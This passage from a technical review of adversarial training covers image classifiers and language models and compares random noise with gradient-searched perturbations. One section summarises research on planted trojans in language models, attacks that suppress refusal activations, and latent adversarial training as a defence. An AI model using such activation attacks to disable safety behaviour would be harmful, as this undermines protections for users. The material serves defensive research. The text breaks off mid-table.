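Alternating training goes wrong on features whose average differs so little between the classes that the attack can reverse the difference. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and the attack budget is 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack moves the averages to −0.01 and 0.01, so a classifier fitted to this data gives the feature a negative weight. The next attack then moves the averages to 0.03 and −0.03, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that with enough such features the weights never settle.

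They simulated this with one robust feature, which matches the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak ones like the feature above. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Direct minimisation reached about 70% on both, which is what the robust feature alone can achieve. Both procedures used the exact worst perturbation throughout, so the quality of the inner solution cannot explain the 70-point difference in robust accuracy.

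Direct minimisation and alternating training differ in how long the classifier trains on each set of perturbations. In direct minimisation, the perturbations change whenever the weights do, while alternating training holds them fixed until it has fitted a new classifier. If the classifier takes only one gradient step per round, the two procedures are the same, because the gradient of ε‖w‖₁ is ε sign(w), which is also what the fixed perturbation contributes.

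Experiments on MNIST zeros and ones agree with this. With a budget of 64/255 and five weight updates per round, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% for direct minimisation and 20% for alternating training. With one update per round, the two methods had almost the same robust accuracy. A second update lowered alternating training's accuracy by about 10 points, and a third by almost 20.

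PGD training normally computes new perturbations for every weight update, so it resembles the harmless case. The cycling is a reason not to train for long on stale perturbations, and a more exact solver would not fix it. Balcan and colleagues also found the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the classifier can gain by changing alone. At this equilibrium, the classifier ignores the weak features and the attack moves their averages exactly to zero, which takes half the budget for the feature above. So a classifier that trains to completion on one fixed set of perturbations does best with smaller perturbations than the closed formula gives.

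### Two-layer networks as convex problems

For a network with one hidden layer, the outer problem can also be solved exactly. Each hidden ReLU unit is either on, passing along a positive input, or off, outputting zero. Once the units that are on for each training input are fixed, the output is linear in suitably chosen weights. Listing every possible on-off pattern and giving each its own weights therefore turns training into a single convex problem, in which every local minimum is global. If the network is wide enough, the solution has the same training loss as the best ordinary network.

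Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, extended this to adversarial training. Their formulation requires each unit to stay either on or off over the whole perturbation budget around each training input. The network is then linear within the budget, so the worst case has a closed form, as it does for a linear classifier. The drawback is that this requirement excludes networks whose units switch within the budget.

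The exact version is hopelessly expensive except on tiny problems. With n training points in d dimensions, and r for the rank of the data (usually equal to d), the cost of a standard solver, even without an attacker, grows as

$$d^3r^3\Big(\frac{n}{r}\Big)^{3r}$$

For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, the last factor alone is 10⁶⁰, so Bai and colleagues sample the on-off patterns at random. They prove that after sampling about 40,000 patterns for 1,000 points, one can be 95% confident that another random pattern would have at most a 5% chance of lowering the loss. The theorem does not bound how far the result is from the true optimum, but in their experiments far fewer patterns were enough to train good classifiers.

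Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, replaced the ReLU with a quadratic function. For ℓ2 budgets, they proved that their convex problem, which is solvable in polynomial time, has the same optimum as the original adversarial training problem. On a small breast cancer dataset, adversarial training left clean accuracy unchanged at 99.3% and raised accuracy under the largest FGSM attack from 15.0% to 76.4%.

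They also tried the approach on CIFAR-10 by replacing the last two layers of a trained ResNet-18 and fitting only the new layers by convex adversarial training. They compared it with ordinary training and with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against small changes in the weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 38.6% | 17.0% |
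| Sharpness-aware | 92.8% | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| Convex adversarial, ReLU | 92.0% | 67.6% | 40.05% |
| Convex adversarial, quadratic, 1% of the data | 93.4% | 55.8% | 30.8% |

These figures are probably too high. The ordinary network keeps 17% accuracy at 8/255, whereas ordinary networks normally fall to about 1% or less under PGD, so the attack was presumably weak. The method also leaves most of the network alone, and its exact solution covers only changes to the features that enter the last two layers. A small change to the image can move those features much further than the training allowed for. None of the comparisons in Kuelbs and colleagues includes a PGD-trained network, so they don't show how much an exact solution improves on PGD.

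### Maximising the wrong loss

Even if a solver found the true maximum in a deep network, it would be maximising the cross-entropy loss, which is a proxy for the attacker's goal of causing an error. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For example, suppose there are three classes and two allowed perturbations. The first leaves the correct class at 40% and the others at 30% each, so the prediction is still right. The second leaves the correct class at 45% but raises a wrong one to 50%, which causes an error. The cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an exact solver would pick the first and miss the error.

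*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the attacker and the network different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises that class's raw score furthest above the correct class's, then keeps the most successful of these perturbations. The network trains on the perturbed image with cross-entropy as usual. This takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, compared with one for PGD.

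Its main advantage is in avoiding robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images. Cevher's slides show learning curves for ten-step PGD training and for the new method with the same number of steps, and only the PGD curve has this decline. Changing the attacker's objective helped here without more gradient steps per search.

More exact perturbations also don't make up for a shortage of training images. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that, for perturbations people can notice, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy when there is little training data, although it helps when there is enough.

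### Upper bounds and distributions

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. If the upper bound is low, no allowed perturbation can cause a high loss. The simplest way to compute this bound is interval arithmetic, which passes the lowest and highest value each unit could take from layer to layer. These ranges soon become far wider than the true ones. Other methods track how the units vary together and give much tighter bounds, so one would expect them to train better networks.

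Tighter bounds often train worse models. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) traces this to how the bounds behave as the weights change. Some tighter bounds make the loss jump when the weights move slightly, while others make it depend on the weights in such a complicated way that gradient descent makes poor progress. Interval bounds are loose but easy to optimise. For training, then, the accuracy of the inner solution matters less than whether its gradient is useful. The collapse of single-step training is consistent with this explanation.

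Another line of work trains on a distribution of high-loss perturbations instead of the single worst one. DALE, which Robey, Chamon and colleagues introduced in 2021 in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, is based on a proof that adversarial training is equivalent to a problem over such distributions. It samples perturbations by taking gradient steps, as PGD does, and adding random noise along the way. PGD is the special case without noise. DALE also limits the clean loss and adjusts the balance between clean and perturbed images to stay within that limit, so its strong results on CIFAR-10 can't be attributed to the noisy sampler alone.

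*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) learns the distribution itself. One version uses a second network to turn an image and random numbers into a perturbation. Danskin's theorem does not apply directly because the set of possible distributions may not be compact, so the proof needs extra assumptions. Both methods depend on gradients to find the damaging region, and the randomness spreads the training over that region instead of concentrating it on one point.

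### Checking PGD with an exact search

For small ReLU networks, a mixed-integer program can establish whether any damaging perturbation exists. Suppose that a unit's input z lies between l and u over the whole budget. If l is at least zero the unit is always on, and if u is at most zero it is always off. Otherwise the program introduces a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and describes the unit's output v by

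$$v\ge z,\quad v\ge 0,\quad v\le u\,a,\quad v\le z-l(1-a)$$

These force v to equal z when a is 1 and zero when a is 0. Everything else in the program is linear. In the worst case, a solver must try every combination of the a's, so each additional undecided unit can double the work.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made this practical for networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs by first proving that most of the ReLUs can't switch on or off within the budget. For one MNIST classifier and a budget of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. Across their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the search also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack.

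PGD can fall further short when measured by distance. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) computed the smallest perturbations that fool a very small digit classifier. The best iterative attack was near-optimal overall, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% to 40% smaller than the perturbation it found. The paper still concludes that the results justify basing adversarial training on gradient attacks, at least on the datasets it considers.

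Checking a finished network exactly is very different from running an exact solver inside the training loop. Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per image on an eight-processor machine to check a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. At that speed, one pass through the 60,000 training images would take 59 hours, and the solver would also have to recalculate the bounds on every unit after each weight update. The network was also an easy case, because its training had already encouraged tight bounds. In addition, the solver searches only for a perturbation that causes an error, while training requires the one that gives the highest loss.

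Exact checks therefore work only for small or easily verified networks, such as the digit classifiers on which Wong and colleagues found that single-step and PGD training performed almost equally well. For other networks, the smallest damaging perturbation can only be bounded. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the smallest damaging perturbation that PGD could find with the largest budget that convex methods could prove safe, for ten MNIST images. On networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the provable budget was between 1.5 and 5 times smaller, and even the best convex bounds of this type did not close the gap. PGD may be almost exact on such networks, or it may be far from exact. For the networks that people use on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, nobody can yet train one copy with PGD and another on the true maximisers, which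 would settle whether a more exact solver makes a more robust model.

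## Is random noise enough when training language models?

A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, but any change to a word produces another word or a misspelling, with no continuous range in between for gradient steps to move through. Most work on language models therefore perturbs numbers inside the network instead of the text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Later layers turn the embeddings into further lists of numbers, called internal activations. Both are continuous, so random noise and gradient steps work on them as they do on images.

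*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applied adversarial training to word embeddings. A perturbed embedding matches no real word, so an attacker who can only type text cannot produce it. The paper therefore proposed the method purely as a regulariser, to make a classifier more accurate on ordinary text. Later researchers have also perturbed activations to make harmful behaviour harder to trigger. Random noise is more likely to be enough for improving ordinary accuracy, because that does not require finding the worst case.

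### What the budget means inside a language model

We can see how much a budget of 8/255 changes an image, but embeddings have no natural unit. If training doubled every embedding and halved the weights applied to them, the model's outputs would stay the same, but a perturbation of fixed length would have half the effect. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embeddings to mean zero and variance one over the training text.

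One way to interpret the budget is to check whether a perturbed embedding is still closest to its own word. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the embeddings of 5,200 training examples and looked up the nearest token each time. No token changed at the noise levels they used for training. Real misspellings move the embeddings further. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen and colleagues show that deleting one letter from "card" produces two rare fragments, "c" and "rd", whose embeddings are far from the original, so a small budget around the correct spelling does not cover such misspellings.

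Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, limit how much the perturbation raises the loss, instead of limiting its length. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 questions, each in its original wording and ten paraphrases. The paraphrase that got the worst answer tended to be further from the original in the model's activations, although the correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was only 0.36. Their inner search therefore makes the perturbation as long as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value, because they assume a true paraphrase would not raise the loss much. Training on these perturbations raised the win rate on the worst paraphrases by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

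Budgets are even harder to set for activations, because their scale varies between neurons and layers. When Cohen and colleagues moved their perturbations from the embeddings to deeper layers, a classifier's accuracy fell from 58% to 6–7%. Comparisons between noise and gradient search are therefore not very informative unless each method has a suitable budget and layer.

### Noise and search as regularisers

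Miyato and colleagues compared random noise with two ways of searching for a perturbation. Their adversarial training takes one gradient step that makes the correct label less likely. Virtual adversarial training needs no label, because it looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's output probabilities. The gradient of that change is zero at the clean input, so the search first adds a small random vector and computes the gradient there. As controls, they replaced each search's perturbations with Gaussian noise of scaled length.

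They tested a recurrent network, an older type of language model, on telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB) and sorting Wikipedia pages into 14 categories (DBpedia). The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Training | IMDB | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.39% | 0.90% |
| Noise, labelled text | 7.20% | 0.85% |
| Noise, labelled and unlabelled text | 6.78% | not applicable |
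| Adversarial | 6.21% | 0.79% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 0.76% |

Every method that searched for a perturbation did better than all those that used random noise. On the film reviews, noise on labelled text gave about a sixth of the improvement from adversarial training. When unlabelled text was added, noise gave about two-fifths of the improvement from virtual adversarial training. The differences on DBpedia were tiny. Noise corrected about 35 more pages out of 70,000.

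The embeddings changed in a similar way. The classifier has to tell "good" from "bad", but the two words occur in the same kinds of sentence, so before any perturbation "bad" was the third-closest word to "good". Noise training moved it only to sixth, while adversarial training moved it to 19th.

Four years later, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, reached a different result with larger pretrained models. They started from SMART, a method that adds a penalty to the training loss:

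$$\lambda\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here p(x) is the model's output probabilities, KL_S measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. SMART approximates the maximum with gradient steps. Aghajanyan and colleagues replaced δ with a single random draw z and called the result R3F:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(x),\,p(x+z)\big)$$

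If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, a standard training step takes the equivalent of three forward passes, R3F four, and SMART at least six. FreeLB, another method with a gradient search, takes the same amount of compute as SMART. The table shows scores for RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained language model, on recognising duplicate questions (QQP), judging grammar (CoLA) and classifying film reviews (SST-2).

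| Fine-tuning | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| Standard, longer training and a corrected optimiser | 92.2 | 69.4 | 96.9 |
| FreeLB | 92.6 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| SMART | 92.4 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| R3F | 92.4 | 71.2 | 97.0 |

These differences are too small to rank the last three methods, especially since the R3F scores are the best of ten runs and the FreeLB and SMART scores come from earlier papers. In median scores, R3F was ahead of SMART on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another (91.10 against 90.85), and behind on SST-2 (96.2 against 96.6). These results show no clear benefit from the search, which requires extra computation.

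It is less certain that the noise caused the improvement. Its standard deviation is only 0.00001, and for small noise the penalty is proportional to the variance, here about 10⁻¹⁰, so the penalty would matter only if the outputs were extremely sensitive to the noise. Aghajanyan and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's units during training. If the two forward passes switch off different units, most of the difference between their outputs may come from dropout. A run with dropout and no added noise would separate the two effects.

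R3F has almost the same objective as the random-noise control that Miyato and colleagues used on unlabelled text, which performed clearly worse than searching for an adversarial perturbation. The model used with R3F was much larger and had been trained on far more text, so a search may have helped it less, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify why their results differ.

### NEFTune and the length of answers

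NEFTune uses larger noise and no penalty. During instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and answers, it adds uniform noise to every embedding and otherwise leaves training unchanged. For a text of L tokens with d numbers in each embedding, every number moves by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}$$

The Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation is then about α/√3, regardless of the text's length. With α = 5, 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, no number changes by more than 0.0035.

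Jain and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 rated a model's answers to 805 instructions above those of an older OpenAI model. Training with random noise raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate from 57.7% to 72.8%, averaged over four training datasets. The largest gain was on the Alpaca dataset, from 29.8% to 64.7%. Scores on standard multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change.

Part of this gain is stylistic, because NEFTune models write longer answers, which human and machine judges both tend to prefer. Jain and colleagues tested this with an earlier model, LLaMA-1-7B, trained on Alpaca.

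| Model | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.4% | 375 |
| Standard, forced to continue | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| Standard, asked for long and comprehensive answers | 48.0% | 621 |
| NEFTune | 62.0% | 1,058 |

Length alone explains little of NEFTune's gain, since forcing the standard model to write as much as the NEFTune model raised its win rate by only six points. However, simply asking for fuller answers gave about half of the gain. Jain and colleagues think that noise stops a model from copying the wording and length of its training answers too closely. The NEFTune model's higher loss on its training data and slightly lower loss on another instruction dataset support this.

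Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune's random noise directly with FreeLB's search. LLaMA-1-7B, trained on a dataset of more complex instructions, had a win rate of 62.3% with standard training, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune, this time with ChatGPT as the judge. NEFTune's lead over FreeLB is about 32 of the 805 test instructions. The size of that lead is uncertain because, although they tuned FreeLB's settings, they also chose NEFTune's noise level by its score on the same benchmark. Still, the result gives no reason to use the extra computation that the search requires in this setting.

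### Small datasets and misspelled text

Cohen and colleagues argue that random noise is not enough, at least for small datasets. They study parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest of the pretrained model fixed. They make the geometric argument that random noise seldom lines up with the gradient, and they also tested random noise directly by using NEFTune as a baseline.

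Their basic method takes one FGSM step from the clean embeddings. To handle misspellings, they apply their gradient-guided search over single-character edits to some examples in each batch and the FGSM step to the rest. The table shows results for DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, on answering questions (SQuAD, 500 training examples) and classifying how two words are related (BLESS, 1,000 examples).

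| Test | Standard | NEFTune | FGSM on embeddings | FGSM and character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, clean | 55.0% | 55.0% | 57.8% | not reported |
| SQuAD, characters deleted | 51.6% | 51.5% | 54.1% | not reported |
| BLESS, clean | 89.8% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| BLESS, characters deleted | 60.7% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| BLESS, characters swapped | 56.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 62.8% |

The gradient step helped on SQuAD, but noise did not. On BLESS neither helped much, but searching over actual misspellings added four to six points. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, Cohen and colleagues report that the gradient step beat both standard training and NEFTune by three to eight points when they changed one word or character in each test sentence.

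These comparisons do not show that noise and gradient steps had equally suitable budgets. The gradient step moves each number in an embedding by 0.0001. At NEFTune's lowest standard setting, noise on a 20-token sentence with 768 numbers per token would move each number by up to 0.04, which is 400 times as far. Accuracy depends heavily on the budget. With 1,000 Banking77 examples, it was 66.4% without perturbations and 72.9% with gradient steps of 0.0001, but 63.0% with steps of 0.001 and 4.4% with steps of 0.01. Cohen and colleagues chose their gradient step size from such a comparison. Without a similar search over noise levels, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the gradient.

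The search also helped mainly when few weights were trainable. On a small part of Banking77, it raised clean accuracy by 23.6 points with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of weights, but by only 1.3 points when all the weights were trained. Most of NEFTune's successes came from training all the weights on tens of thousands of examples, so the two sets of results conflict less than the arguments behind them.

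For models that write their answers, the results were inconsistent. After fine-tuning on 200 examples, FreeLB scored below NEFTune on SQuAD (57.0% against 59.7%) but well above it on questions about tweets (76.6% against 69.3%). Cohen and colleagues found their own embedding method less effective for such tasks and replaced it with a search over rewritten questions, in which GPT-5.2 writes five or ten versions of each training example and the model trains on the one with the highest loss. This raised the tweet score to 80.8%. Some of that gain may come from the extra text rather than from choosing the worst version. Training on a randomly chosen rewrite would test this.

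For ordinary fine-tuning with plenty of data, noise is a reasonable first choice. It did about as well as a gradient search in one study of pretrained models and better in another, with less computation. With only a few hundred examples, a gradient step may add a few points. If the likely errors are known, such as typing mistakes, there is better evidence for training on those errors than for using noise or a gradient step.

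### Harmful behaviour

A user who wants a harmful answer can keep trying prompts until one works, so robustness to harmful behaviour brings back the worst case. Developers cannot search all possible prompts. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, search the activations instead, on the theory that a perturbation there can trigger a failure for which nobody has found a prompt. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g the part after it, the objective is

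$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Their control uses random perturbations of the same length, so it directly tests whether the search matters. They trained each model on data with planted "trojans", unwanted responses to particular triggers. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with perturbations from one of three sources: a gradient search in the activations, a gradient search in the inputs or embeddings, or random noise in the activations. They varied the budget and saved the model at several points to compare the trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness.

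On ImageNet photographs, the search in the activations gave all the best trade-offs. The results for text were closer. One experiment trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of people being injured and tested it on examples that people had written to fool such classifiers. The search in the activations did best when the trade-off was fairly even, but not everywhere. It improved the overall trade-off by only about 1% more than the search in the embeddings.

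In the experiment closest to a chatbot's safety training, Llama-2-7b-chat was trained first on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable answers, then on desirable answers alone. A larger rise in its loss on undesirable answers indicates that it forgot them more thoroughly. With one dataset, no method raised this loss without also raising the loss on desirable answers. With the other, searching for perturbations in the activations worked better than searching in the embeddings. For removing trojans, which of these two methods worked better depended on the dataset, and in some settings all three kinds of training, including training with noise, made the trojans stronger.

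Casper and colleagues conclude that the search in the activations usually gives better trade-offs than random noise. For text, however, they show the noise results only in scatter plots, while their summary figures compare the two searches with each other. They also did not test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested the same kind of search against an attack that suppresses the activation pattern most associated with refusing. When they built the attack from each model's own activations, the original Llama-2-7b-chat still refused 20.4% of harmful requests, compared with 38.1% for the version trained with a search in the embeddings and 16.9% for the version trained with a search in the activations. Against attacks built from other models, the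 version trained with a search in the activations did slightly better than the original. Abbas and colleagues call the training perturbations "noise", but they come from a gradient search, and the study didn't train a model on random ones. It therefore shows that a search in the activations can fail to help, but not that random noise would do better.

### Training on random activation perturbations

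In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use only random perturbations to defend against attacks that alter a model's activations to make it give unsafe answers. They trained on 60% of a collection of 4,862 cases and tested on the rest. The cases came from eight models, and in each one, perturbing a particular layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one.

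For each training case, they add random noise at the recorded layer and train the model to still give its original safe answer. Training takes only 20 steps. They then average the new weights with the original ones, in a proportion that keeps accuracy on a common-sense test within five points of its original level. The direction of the noise is random, but the layer is chosen using records of where earlier perturbations succeeded.

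The table gives the attack's average success rate at the most vulnerable layer and the layers next to it, along with accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Mathematics before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32% | 18% | 39% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57% | 22% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 42% | 23% | 65% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 29% | 9% | 91% | 87% |
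| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 19% | 41% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 28% | 82% | 79% |

The defence reduced the attack's success on all six models, by 7 to 35 points. Gu and colleagues rescale the noise to the same mean and standard deviation as the activations, so each perturbation is roughly as large as the activation it changes. Noise this large can disrupt a refusal without pointing in a rare direction, which may be why training on random draws helps here.

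The test also uses random perturbations, so it resembles testing an FGSM-trained image classifier with FGSM. It shows that training on noise protects against similar noise, but a gradient search could still find directions that random draws miss. The main results also compare each trained model with the original, not with one trained on the same safe answers without noise, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training on safe answers.

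There is too little evidence to say whether random noise is enough to prevent harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues' comparison favours searched perturbations, but the advantage is clear only for images. A more useful test would be to train copies of one chat model on the same data with random noise, with searched perturbations and with neither, tuning the budget of each method separately. All the copies would then be attacked with both jailbreak prompts and gradient-guided changes to their activations.

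## How do noise and worst-case training change accuracy across classes?

Two image classifiers can have the same average accuracy but very different accuracies on individual classes. The table gives invented clean accuracies for two classifiers on four equally common classes.

| Class | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 82% | 97% |
| Ship | 81% | 95% |
| Dog | 79% | 75% |
| Cat | 78% | 53% |
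| Average | 80% | 80% |

Class disparity, measured as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst classes, is 4 points for A and 44 points for B. Researchers also report the accuracy of the weakest class, or the variance between classes. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.6 points for A and 17.8 for B. The same measures apply to robust accuracy. An undefended network usually has no disparity in robust accuracy, but only because every class is close to 0%.

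### Cats and cars

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured accuracy for each class on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. It compared ordinary training with PGD training at a budget of 8/255, using a variant of ResNet-18.

| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Under PGD attack, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
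| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Average of all ten classes | 94.2% | 83.8% | 44.7% |

PGD training widened the gap in clean accuracy between cars and cats from 9.5 to 28.7 points, and the gap under attack was 48.4 points. Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with a wider network, with ℓ2 budgets and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, the digits 3 and 8 were among the hardest for the ordinary network, and PGD training reduced their clean accuracy the most.

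The disparity between classes remained under TRADES, the variant with an output penalty. With a weak penalty, clean accuracy was 85.4% on average and 68.8% for the weakest class. A penalty six times as strong lowered these to 80.4% and 60.9%. It raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 50.7% on average and from 15.3% to 22.4% for the weakest class, so the gap between them was about 27 points with the weak penalty and 28 with the strong one.

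### Why the harder class loses more

Xu and colleagues explain the effect using two classes with bell-shaped distributions, one compact and one spread out. The spread-out class is harder because more of its examples fall on the wrong side of any reasonable boundary. They prove that minimising robust error instead of clean error moves a linear classifier's boundary closer to the spread-out class.

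In a one-dimensional example, the compact class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Ordinary training puts the boundary at −0.34, where the two densities are equal. An attacker who can move each input by 1 shifts the compact class to the right and the spread-out class to the left. The compact class is then twice as dense as the other at the old boundary, so moving the boundary to the right prevents more errors than it causes. The table shows the best boundary and the resulting errors for three training objectives.

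| Training | Boundary | Clean error, compact | Clean error, spread out | Error under attack, compact | Error under attack, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | −0.10 | 2.9% | 14.7% | 18.5% | 29.1% |
| Worst case, budget 1 | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Worst-case training lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it does this by making the classifier less accurate on the spread-out class, whose error rises by ten points even under attack. The objective includes only the average, so gains elsewhere can outweigh this loss.

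Noise training moves the boundary in the same direction as worst-case training, because adding the same noise to both classes makes their spreads more alike. The shift is smaller, and would be much smaller still for images, where random changes to thousands of pixel values largely cancel while an attack's changes add up.

In this example, worst-case training improves the clean accuracy of the compact class, whereas PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of every CIFAR-10 class. Xu and colleagues therefore add many weak features whose averages differ so little between the classes that the attack can reverse the difference. A robust classifier cannot rely on these features, so the clean error of both classes rises. They prove that the spread-out class again loses more accuracy.

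Differences in spread may not explain why cats are hard, though. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) found no correlation between a class's variance and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a strong one between its robust accuracy and its average distance from the other classes. They also trained robust classifiers on cats and four other classes. With the same cat images, cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five when the other classes were animals and the highest when they were vehicles and other non-animals.

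Lee and colleagues proved for two classes with bell-shaped distributions that the disparity shrinks as the classes move farther apart. Their proof assumes that one class is more spread out, because two equally common classes with equal spreads would have equal errors at any distance. But with three classes in a row, the middle one can lose examples on both sides even if all three have the same spread. Similarity to several neighbours is therefore a better explanation for the low accuracy on cats. Training can still improve average accuracy by lowering accuracy on one class if it gains more on another.

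### Larger training budgets

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) varied the training budget while keeping the test attack fixed. The table shows accuracy under FGSM at 16/255 for a ResNet-50 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the standard deviation across the ten classes, calculated from the paper's variances.

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average | Standard deviation |
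|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 11.1 points |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 15.4 points |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 17.7 points |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 19.7 points |

As the training budget grew, accuracy rose 28 points on ships and fell four points on cats. Ma and colleagues also proved, for linear classifiers and two classes with bell-shaped distributions, that the variance in robust accuracy across classes grows with the training budget as long as that budget is no larger than the attacker's. The same happens in the one-dimensional example.

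The loss for cats is less certain than the table suggests, because FGSM is a weak attack. The network trained at 4/255 had an average accuracy of 28.9% under FGSM but 3.3% under twenty-step PGD. FGSM therefore missed damaging perturbations for most of the images that the network still classified correctly, and the 12.0% for cats is probably much too high.

Under the PGD attack, the standard deviation across classes still rose with the training budget, from 2.6 to 12.4 points. But class accuracies cannot differ much when the model misclassifies nearly every image. As a share of average accuracy, the standard deviation fell from 79% to 52% under PGD but rose from 39% to 48% under FGSM. A larger training budget clearly increases the gap between classes in percentage points, but the evidence on the relative gap depends on the attack.

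### Voting over noise

Xu and colleagues also measured class disparity under randomised smoothing, which runs a noise-trained network on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common prediction. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, cats and dogs again had high clean and certified errors, while cars and ships had low ones. The results appear only in a graph, without exact figures. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between noise and worst-case training, but smoothing also adds noise at test time, so it does not isolate the effect of training.

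Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, separated the two uses of noise. They argue that voting shrinks any decision region that is enclosed on all sides. Suppose that a network answers "cat" everywhere inside a ball of radius R and nowhere outside it. Noise with standard deviation σ moves an image with d pixel values a distance of about σ√d. If this is much larger than R, nearly all noisy copies of an image at the centre land outside the ball, and "cat" loses the vote. With c classes, they proved that the region disappears entirely when

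$$\sigma > R\sqrt{c/d}$$

On CIFAR-10, a compact region of radius 10 disappears when σ exceeds 0.57. An infinite cone-shaped region does not disappear, but its tip retreats in proportion to σ, and the tips of narrow cones retreat faster than those of wide ones. A flat boundary between two classes does not move. Classes that occupy compact regions therefore lose the most from voting.

The next table shows the lowest and highest class accuracy after voting, for networks with and without noise training. Before smoothing, the ordinary network's class accuracies ranged from 78% to 96%.

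| σ | Ordinary training, weakest and strongest class | Noise training, weakest and strongest class |
|---|---|---|
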